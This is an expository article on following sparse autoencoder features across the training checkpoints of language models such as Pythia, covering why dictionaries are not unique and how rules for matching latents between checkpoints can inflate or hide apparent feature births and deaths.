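# Following sparse autoencoder features across the training checkpoints of a language model

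## Checkpoints, sparse autoencoders and the problem of identity over time

A large language model learns through many thousands of small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it predicts the next word from the preceding text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers fit to the model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can inspect one at a time. Most researchers who use SAEs study a finished model. Fewer fit SAEs at several points in one training run to learn which parts form early, which last to the end and which disappear.

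Training an SAE twice on the same model produces somewhat different features. So when a feature appears at one checkpoint and is missing at the next, the model may have lost something, or the SAE trained on the later checkpoint may only have divided the same activity differently.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one step of its training. Training takes weeks and hardware fails, so developers save checkpoints to restart a crashed run from the last copy. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM360* that these copies also let researchers resume training partway through with other data or settings, or reproduce a rare fault such as a sudden spike in the training loss. Most developers who release a model release only the final weights.

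The best-known exception, and the running case from here on, is Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each of the 16 models comes with 154 checkpoints:

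- the untrained model at step 0;
- ten early checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512;
- 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

A step is one update of the weights. Every Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Step 10,000 is therefore about 21 billion tokens into training, and the last step about 300 billion. EleutherAI stores each checkpoint under its step number, so a user can load the model as it stood at step 3,000 by asking for "step3000", according to the model card for *Pythia-70M*.

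The spacing of checkpoints affects any count of changes between them. The amount of text the model has seen doubles from step 1,000 to step 2,000, but grows by only 0.7% from step 142,000 to step 143,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines all 154 checkpoints for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a given task. SAE studies often use fewer, since every extra checkpoint means more dictionary training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used seven, at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Their first interval covers less than 1% of training, and their third covers about a fifth.

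Other developers now publish as much or more. Liu and colleagues released 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 143 of CrystalCoder, a related model oriented toward code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) releases all intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training and names Marin and Apertus as projects with a similar policy. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) draws on several of these families and takes about 20 checkpoints from each model. It leaves out the Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they perform too poorly. SAE studies of training rely on such small models, and Stecher and colleagues worked at 160 and 410 million parameters.

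A series of checkpoints is only useful if all of them come from one run, and it is easy to mix runs by mistake. The Allen Institute for AI published extra early checkpoints for a one-billion-parameter model as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, one every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. These come from a later re-run. It started from the same weights at step 0, but large-scale training is not fully deterministic, and the institute warns that the two runs are not identical. Anyone who joins the early series to the original run is therefore comparing two different models at the point where they meet. Similarly, the page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* served a different model, trained on the deduplicated text, before 27 February 2026.

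Repeating a training run with different random seeds helps researchers tell whether a change is typical of training or specific to one run. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 Pythia runs, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and provides about 7,000 new checkpoints. These runs do not remove the variation that comes from the SAE's own random seed.

### Activations and why single neurons are hard to read

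To study a checkpoint, a researcher runs text through it and records its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between input and prediction. These are usually recorded from the residual stream. All the models above are transformers, which keep one vector for every token in the text. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it, and the residual stream is the running sum. The vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, 768 in Pythia-160M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

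Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, write an activation as $\mathbf{x}^{(l,\mathcal{C},q,t)}$, where $l$ is the layer, $\mathcal{C}$ the surrounding text, $q$ the token and $t$ the training step. All tracking starts from pairs of activations that differ only in $t$, such as the vectors for the same token in the same text, at the same layer, at steps 10,000 and 20,000 of one model's training.

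Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails, for reasons that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) set out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Individual neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several unrelated contexts. A common hypothesis is that superposition causes this. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than 512 things if their directions overlap a little. The overlap produces interference, which does little harm as long as only a few of the things are present at once. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. When Cunningham and colleagues looked for the coordinate that best represented an apostrophe, they found one that carried different information at different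 levels of activation.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose superposition is roughly right, and each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock. Then it should be possible to learn the stock from examples. An SAE attempts this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they are

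$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ numbers and produces a longer list $\mathbf{z}$ with $n$ numbers. The function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the $n$ positions is one latent, and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector. Written out, it computes

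$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$: the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full set of latents is the dictionary.

Nothing so far makes $\mathbf{z}$ sparse. The older remedy is a penalty in the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

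$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all latent activations, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of each direction. The L1 penalty also pushes all activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large, a side effect that Gao and colleagues object to.

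Their alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents, written $L_0$, in advance, whereas with L1 it results from tuning $\lambda$. Xu and colleagues use the L1 form, while Stecher and colleagues use TopK with $k=32$ and 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. For Pythia-160M, this gives 49,152 latents, of which at most 32 are active on any one token.

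Many latents in a large dictionary end up dead, meaning that they never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

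The cut-off for "dead" is a convention that varies a good deal between papers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the word only for units that never activate. Stecher and colleagues call a latent alive only if it activates on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 token positions, which is a demanding test for a sparse dictionary. If at most 32 latents are active per token, the activation rates of all latents sum to at most 32, so no more than 6,400 of the 49,152 latents (13%) can reach 0.5%. A latent whose rate falls from 0.6% to 0.4% between two checkpoints no longer counts as alive, though it may still respond to the same kind of text.

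### Features and latents

The literature often uses "feature" for two different things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish in their notation. They suppose that activations are sparse combinations of unknown vectors $\mathbf{g}_j$, which belong to the network, and they train a dictionary of vectors $\mathbf{f}_k$ in the hope that every $\mathbf{g}_j$ has some $\mathbf{f}_k$ close to it. From here on, "feature" means a property that the model itself represents with a vector $\mathbf{g}_j$, and "latent" means one unit of a fitted dictionary. Researchers can list, count and plot latents, but they have to infer features.

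Some features may have no close counterpart among the latents. A latent may respond to only part of what a person would call one feature. Cunningham and colleagues studied a latent that activates on some apostrophes but not all, and found others for the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". We can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the model represents one thing here or three. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but researchers would learn nothing from those latents about structure in the model. The activations may also contain something other than a sparse sum of directions, and for that part there would be no $\mathbf{g}_j$ for a latent to match.

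This gap between feature and latent is tolerable for a single finished model, because a latent that picks out legal language is useful whether or not the model "has" precisely that feature. The gap matters more in tracking, where researchers make claims about features appearing and disappearing but their raw data are lists of latents.

### The identity problem

Write $M_t$ for the model at step $t$ and $D_t$ for a dictionary fitted to it. The dictionary depends on more than the model:

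$$D_t = \mathrm{Fit}(M_t, r_t),$$

where $r_t$ stands for everything else that goes into the fit, such as the starting weights of the SAE and the order in which it sees the data. Someone who compares $D_{10{,}000}$ with $D_{20{,}000}$ has changed $M$ and $r$ together. If the fit had only one possible outcome for a given model, $r$ would not matter. It does matter: as the full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

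Suppose a dictionary fitted at step 10,000 contains a latent that activates on the names of months. A researcher fits a new dictionary at step 20,000 and looks for a latent whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.5 with those of the first. The highest correlation is 0.29, so the researcher records that the feature has disappeared.

One possible cause is that the model stopped representing "month" as a category of its own as it read another 21 billion tokens over those 10,000 steps. The other is the way the dictionaries were fitted. Suppose the second dictionary has twelve latents, one for each month. If the months are equally common and each latent is either on or off, each of the twelve correlates with the old latent at about $\sqrt{1/12}$, or 0.29. The record then shows one death and twelve births, even if the model represented months in exactly the same way throughout. Fitting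 another dictionary to step 10,000 from a different random seed would help distinguish these causes. If it also has twelve month latents, a change in the model isn't needed to explain the split.

The same doubt applies to totals. Stecher and colleagues report that births per step fall about fortyfold within the first 1% of training, which is a striking claim about how models develop if the births are births of features. They do distinguish a feature that has been broad since step 1,000 from one that looks broad at the end only through "noise in the SAE training". But the fall alone doesn't show how much of the decline would remain without that noise.

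A latent's position in the dictionary can't identify it across checkpoints, because latent 3,071 in one separately trained dictionary has no connection with latent 3,071 in another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this problem for Pythia-160M, using dictionaries fitted to the weights that turn the model's last vector into scores for the next token. SAEs trained independently on 32 snapshots could each reconstruct their own snapshot, but their latent numbering did not carry over from one snapshot to the next. A single SAE trained on the final snapshot provided one numbering for all of them but failed on the early snapshots.

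Researchers have three main ways to link latents across checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint, then pair up the latents that behave most alike. Xu and colleagues use a warm start, training each dictionary from the weights of the previous one so that each latent keeps its number. *Crosscoding Through Time* trains one crosscoder on all the chosen checkpoints together. A crosscoder is a dictionary with one shared set of latents and a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint.

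## Why a dictionary is not unique, and what each linking method assumes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define when a dictionary depends only on the model. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs, given unlimited data from the same source, end with nearly the same decoder directions and nearly the same activations on every input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Ordinary SAEs often fail to meet this requirement, even though it is weaker than finding the model's features, since two runs could agree and both be wrong.

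### Reordering and local minima

The arbitrary numbering of latents is not a problem by itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's latents leaves its function unchanged, and that matching the shuffled latents with the originals completely undoes the shuffle.

The non-convexity of the loss causes more trouble, because training can settle in many different local minima depending on where it starts. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they measured between seeds to this. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A model has two features that point along the two axes of a plane and never occur together, and an SAE has two latents, of which at most one may be active. The best solution gives each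 feature its own latent and has no error. But if latent 2 is dead and latent 1 responds to both features by adding $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to the reconstruction, the squared error is $\tfrac12$ whichever feature is present. Changing the decoder alone doesn't reduce the error, since the midpoint is already the best single reconstruction of two different inputs. Nor does changing the encoder alone, as long as latent 2 stays dead, so training can get stuck there.

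That solution is at least visibly worse than the best one. Tang and colleagues also show that when a dictionary has more latents than the model has features, some solutions reach zero error with latents that match none of the features. They tested several designs on synthetic activations built from 1,000 known features. Their TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features and their crosscoder recovered 56%. Recovery meant a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Their theory treats a crosscoder as an SAE on the joined activations of all its sources, so training on all checkpoints at once doesn't remove the ambiguity.

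Two dictionaries can even share all their decoder directions and still differ in which latents are active. For example, if four decoder directions lie in a plane at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, an activation at 45 degrees can be reconstructed exactly from either the outer pair or the inner pair, with two active latents in each case. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any sufficiently accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. This affects any method that matches latents by when they fire.

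Some dictionaries have unique codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) recalls a classical condition based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds $2m$, no activation has two different exact codes with at most $m$ active latents each. In the plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is at most 3, which is too small to guarantee unique codes with two active latents. Such conditions are very hard to check for real dictionaries because there are so many combinations of directions. Nelson and colleagues therefore check a related condition only on the combinations that occur in the data, and their modified SAE is more stable than the standard TopK design. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs can recover features fully, up to reordering, if the features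 are extremely sparse and do not overlap. Many categories in language overlap, so I don't expect that condition to hold for most of a language model's features.

### More candidates than latents

A model may represent far more features than a dictionary has latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out which features get a latent in a simplified setting, where every feature is either on or off and its direction is orthogonal to all the others. A feature present on a fraction $p$ of tokens adds $p$ to the average loss without a latent and $\lambda p$ with one, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty. A latent therefore reduces the loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of $N$ latents covers the $N$ most frequent features.

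If the model acquires one new, common feature between two checkpoints, that feature takes a latent in the new dictionary, and the rarest feature in the old dictionary loses its latent. Comparing the dictionaries would then wrongly suggest that the model had lost the rare feature, although the model represents it exactly as before. Features near the cut-off also reduce the loss by almost the same amount, so small random differences in training can decide which rare features get a latent.

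A dictionary is also ambiguous when a property needs more than one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the days of the week lie on a closed loop in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE can cover such a loop with latents that each respond to one stretch of it. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a plain circle, and the SAEs tiled it in this way with 4, 8 and 24 latents. The tiling disappeared when they also varied the points' distance from the centre. They leave open how common such tiling is in real models.

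The starting point for tiling a circle is arbitrary. If a set of eight equal tiles is rotated by half a tile, each new decoder direction is 22.5 degrees from its nearest old one. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, which looks like an excellent match, but each new latent shares only half its inputs with that old latent. If latents are simply on or off, the correlation between the two is 0.43. A researcher who requires 0.5 would record eight deaths and eight births, even though the circle has not changed.

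Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such equally valid tilings explain part of the instability between seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a shared plane. Those 20 reappeared in a new dictionary only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared nearly every time. The dictionaries still recovered the plane much more consistently than the directions within it. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the mechanism produces all the unstable latents in real models.

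### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting happens when several narrow latents in one dictionary replace a broad latent in another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a small "l". A different dictionary might have a single latent for both. If capitals make up a fifth of the cases, the same arithmetic as for the twelve months gives a correlation with the old broad latent of about $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, for the small-"l" latent and about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, for the capital-"L" latent. At a threshold of 0.5, the record shows one survival and one birth, or one survival and one death if the dictionary with the two narrow latents comes first.

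Latents can also combine. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary needs one active latent per object instead of two, so it is sparser, even though the model has no separate feature for blue squares.

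Feature absorption also reduces the number of active latents, but it makes a general latent miss some of the words it should cover. Because "short" always starts with "S", an SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" and leave the general latent off for that word. Chanin and colleagues found this in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The "starts with S" latent was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short". When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The model still had the first-letter information, but the SAE encoded it in the "short" latent instead of the general one.

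In a tracking study, absorption can look like specialisation. If a later dictionary absorbs more words than an earlier one, the general latent fires less often and may fall below the cut-off for being alive. Its decoder direction stays the same, so a comparison of directions would miss the change. The specific latent's direction does change. If "short" and "starts with S" are equally strong and at right angles, absorption turns the decoder direction of the "short" latent by 45 degrees, giving a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its original direction. Absorbing a second general feature of the same strength would lower the similarity to 0.58, and at a threshold of 0.7 the latent would appear to die and a new one would appear to form.

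Feature hedging occurs when a dictionary has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The second feature occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first's appearances. The latent learned mostly the first feature but mixed in the second at about a quarter of the strength, because this lowered the average reconstruction error. If a later dictionary has a spare latent for the second feature, the record shows a birth, although the feature was in the model all along. The old latent also loses the part it had mixed in, which changes its direction slightly. In this example, its cosine similarity to its former self is still about 0.97, so the false birth is the more serious error.

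Changing the size of the dictionary doesn't solve both problems, since absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries and hedging in narrower ones.

### Why directions are comparable within one run

Comparing decoder directions only makes sense if both dictionaries describe activations in the same coordinates. If we rotate every vector in a model's residual stream by the same rotation $R$ and adjust each layer's weights to compensate, the model's predictions stay the same, but each feature now points along $R\mathbf{g}_j$ instead of $\mathbf{g}_j$. In a real transformer, the normalization steps restrict which rotations leave the predictions unchanged.

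Training does not align the coordinates of two models that start from different random weights. Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so even if both models represented months, their month directions would probably look unrelated. This applies to the *PolyPythias* runs with different seeds, which researchers can compare by recording which latents fire on the same text, or by first fitting a transformation from one model's activations to the other's.

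Dictionaries trained on a single model don't have this problem, and Leask and colleagues could move latents from one to another without any transformation. Checkpoints of one run are close to this case, because each comes from the previous one through small updates and no step re-randomizes the coordinates. Xu and colleagues formally support this intuition with a continuity theorem for their warm-start method.

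Small updates can still add up to a large change over thousands of steps, especially early in training. A feature whose direction turns by more than about 46 degrees fails a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, even if later layers have adjusted to use it exactly as before. The shared coordinates therefore justify comparing neighbouring checkpoints better than they justify comparing the first with the last.

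### What each linking method assumes

Matching separately trained dictionaries assumes that a feature keeps a similar direction or firing pattern and has its own latent in both dictionaries. The typical error is false turnover, because splitting, absorption, hedging and a turned tiling can each break a match without any change in the model. A stricter similarity threshold produces more false births and deaths, while a looser one links latents that capture different features. No threshold is standard. After exploring the data, Leask and colleagues used a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 dictionaries and 0.4 for Gemma 2 dictionaries.

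Shared starting weights can instead inflate the number of matches. Google DeepMind initialized all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching latents between layers likely depended on that shared seed. A researcher who uses one seed for the dictionaries at every checkpoint may similarly find more matches than the model alone would produce.

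A warm start assumes that each latent keeps the same feature from one checkpoint to the next. Training begins near the old solution and tends to stay there, which avoids much of the false turnover but can create false continuity. For example, latent 3,071 keeps its number even if it gradually comes to respond to something else. A new feature may also be missed for a while if no latent is free to represent it, or if an existing latent broadens to include it, as in the two-feature example.

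A latent's direction can also change while its index stays the same, even if the model does not change. Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B and continued training it, alongside a copy without the extra latent. The new latent learned to respond to style sheet links in web pages. An existing latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use, lost part of its direction to the new latent, compared with the same latent in the copy. A dead latent that revives during a warm start could have the same effect on its neighbours.

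A crosscoder depends on a different assumption, that one activation value can serve every checkpoint. For a given token, it computes

$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}\mathbf{x}^{(t)}+\mathbf{b}\Big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}^{(t)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that makes $\mathbf{z}$ sparse. The decoder direction of a latent can change in angle and length from one checkpoint to the next, but its activation on that token cannot. Suppose an early checkpoint represents every "May" in the same way, and a later one separates the month from the verb. A single latent that fires on both blurs the change and makes the feature look more constant than it was. Two latents, one for the early pattern and one for the late one, make a gradual narrowing look like a death and a birth.

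A crosscoder with too few latents will also tend to leave out short-lived features. If its loss adds up the errors at seven checkpoints, then by the reasoning of Michaud and colleagues, a latent for a feature present at all seven reduces the loss about seven times as much as one for an equally common feature present at only one.

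## Training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards

Researchers can train an ordinary SAE on each checkpoint separately, and need only add a rule for deciding afterwards which latents match. Different rules can give quite different numbers of births and deaths for the same two dictionaries.

### From dictionaries to lineages

If the researcher compares decoder directions, the procedure has five steps:

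1. Train one SAE on each checkpoint, at the same layer and with the same settings and text.
2. For two neighbouring checkpoints, compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the earlier dictionary and every decoder direction $\mathbf{d}'_j$ in the later one:
$$S_{ij}=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}'_j\rVert}.$$
3. Use this matrix to pair earlier latents with later ones.
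4. Discard every pair whose similarity is below a threshold $\tau$. The remaining pairs are the matches. An earlier latent without a match counts as a death, and a later latent without a match counts as a birth.
5. Repeat this for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and chain the matches into lineages. If latent 12 matches latent 407 at the next checkpoint, and latent 407 matches latent 88 at the one after, the three form one lineage.

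Using the same text in step 1 is important. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs that differ in one setting at a time. When only the random seed differed, about 55% of the 12,288 latents in a dictionary had a match. When the training text differed, only 6% to 29% did, depending on which two collections of text were used. A researcher who changed the text between checkpoints would therefore record a lot of turnover that didn't come from changes in the model.

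The threshold in step 4 limits the change across each link but not across a whole lineage. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent's direction can turn by up to about 46 degrees at each link, so two links can connect latents whose directions are at right angles. Comparing the first latent of a lineage with the last would reveal this accumulated change.

### Three pairing rules

Step 3 leaves open how to choose the pairs. Suppose the earlier dictionary has latents A1, A2 and A3, the later one has B1, B2 and B3, and their similarities are:

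| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs each earlier latent with the most similar later one. It matches both A1 and A2 to B1, and A3 to B2. The pairs are different if the researcher starts from the later dictionary, where the rule matches both B1 and B2 to A1, and B3 to A3.

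The mutual nearest-neighbour rule keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. Here that leaves only A1 with B1.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.25. It doesn't pair A1 with B1, the most similar pair in the matrix, because any pairing that includes that match totals at most 1.85.

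With a threshold of 0.7, the same matrix produces four different records:

| Rule | Matches | Deaths | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from the earlier dictionary | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbour, from the later dictionary | A1–B1, A1–B2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A1–B1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hungarian | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 1 | 1 |

The Hungarian result also depends on A3–B3, a pair that is not kept as a match because its similarity of 0.60 is below the threshold. If the researcher had set all similarities below 0.7 to zero before pairing, matching A1–B1 and A3–B2 would have tied with matching A1–B2 and A2–B1, each with a total similarity of 1.65.

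Nearest-neighbour matching can represent a merger by matching two earlier latents to the same later one, whereas one-to-one matching would count one of them as a death. But nearest-neighbour results depend on which dictionary the search starts from, as *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* gives an extreme example: about 89% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 found a match in a dictionary of 12,288, but only 26% did in the other direction. One-to-one matching could have matched at most 25% of the larger dictionary. Dictionaries for different checkpoints usually have the same nominal size but can have different numbers of dead latents.

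The rules often produce the same pairs. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour when both SAEs came from the same layer of Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that found a match under each rule, and the overlap was 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Each comparison used two dictionaries from a single model. Checkpoints far apart in training have fewer obvious pairs, so the choice of rule could matter more for them.

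The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, so its output needs a similarity threshold. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses the standard terms, calling a latent "shared" if its similarity to its partner passes the threshold and an "orphan" if not. Paulo and Belrose had good reason to set their threshold at 0.7, because the similarities in their data formed two separate groups, one high and one low. They ran the algorithm on the decoder weights and again on the encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities reached 0.7.

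*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that the encoder and decoder pairings agree with probability approaching 1 as the training data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that separate training runs converge to the same latents. If the pairings often disagree, the dictionaries have probably not converged in this way, and a list of births and deaths based on them is less reliable.

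### How similar unrelated latents are

A similarity threshold is informative only if unrelated latents rarely reach it. The simplest way to estimate chance similarity is to compare one decoder direction with $N$ random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions.

If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the decoder direction lies along the first axis, its cosine similarity with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate, $Z$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so the average of $Z^2$ is $1/d$. The typical size of $Z$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d=768$ this is 0.036, which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses as a baseline for comparing text embeddings.

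The best of many random vectors does much better than a typical one. When $d$ is large, $Z$ nearly follows a bell curve, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, apart from a factor that changes slowly. Among $N$ vectors, about $Ne^{-dt^2/2}$ exceed $t$. The best one lies near the point where this number falls to 1:

$$N e^{-dt^2/2}=1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}.$$

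For $N=24{,}576$ and $d=768$, $\ln N$ is 10.11, so $t=\sqrt{20.22/768}\approx 0.16$. This is a slight overestimate because of the omitted factor, and the typical value is closer to 0.15.

That is the chance level for a single latent's best match. The highest value in the whole similarity matrix is the maximum of $N^2$ comparisons, which doubles the logarithm and gives about 0.23. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) covers a closely related case, the largest correlation among $N$ random vectors, which has the same leading term, $\sqrt{4\ln N/d}$. In both cases, random directions would fall far short of a threshold of 0.7.

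Decoder directions aren't random, though, because SAEs learn them from activations that vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) found that the variance along the strongest direction at layer 6 of Pythia-160M was about 380 times the average over all directions. The activations have 768 dimensions, so that one direction accounts for about half of the total variance.

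If every decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with some common direction and is otherwise random, two unrelated latents have an average similarity of $0.5^2=0.25$ instead of zero. For the best match among 24,576 latents, the random remainder can add about $0.75\times0.16=0.12$, which brings the chance level to 0.37.

The chance level can also change during training. Stecher and colleagues report that at layer 5 of Pythia-160M, the effective rank of the activations (a measure of how many directions share the variance) falls from 220 at step 10,000 to 55 at step 143,000. If 24,576 decoder directions were spread evenly over 220 dimensions, the best match expected by chance would have a similarity of about 0.27. Over 55 dimensions, it would be about 0.5. (The formula gives 0.6 for 55 dimensions, but it is less accurate in so few dimensions.) SAEs also learn features that contribute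 little variance, so real decoder directions probably spread over more dimensions than this. Still, a fixed threshold may become easier to pass as training goes on, which would make late checkpoints look more stable than they are.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives a real example of high similarity without a match. A latent for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Its nearest neighbour there had a similarity of 0.35, compared with the 0.13 that the formula gives for 768 random vectors. That neighbour responded to words such as "suggest" and "note", and the next nearest to "surely" and "no doubt", so the similarity probably comes partly from related meanings and not only from shared directions.

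Because of these effects, the formula is best treated as a lower limit on the chance level. A researcher could get a more realistic estimate by drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations and running the whole pairing procedure on them.

### Comparing directions or firing patterns

Instead of decoder directions, a researcher can compare when latents fire. Both checkpoints process the same fixed set of tokens, and each latent produces one activation $a(s)$ for each token $s$. The correlation between an earlier latent $u$ and a later latent $v$ is

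$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a_v(s)-\bar a_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (a_v(s)-\bar a_v)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ is a latent's average activation over the whole set. The pairing rules and the threshold then work as before, with $r$ in place of cosine similarity.

The correlation between two latents must include tokens on which either latent is inactive. *SharedSAE* (2026) keeps these tokens because one latent firing while the other doesn't is a real difference between them. For example, suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 20,000 tokens, but only 10 of those tokens are the same. If they fire equally strongly each time, their correlation is about 0.1. On the 10 shared tokens alone, they would appear to match perfectly.

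Two latents that each fire only once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1, but this is weak evidence that they represent the same feature. *SharedSAE* therefore requires both latents to fire at least 10 times when it matches separately trained dictionaries.

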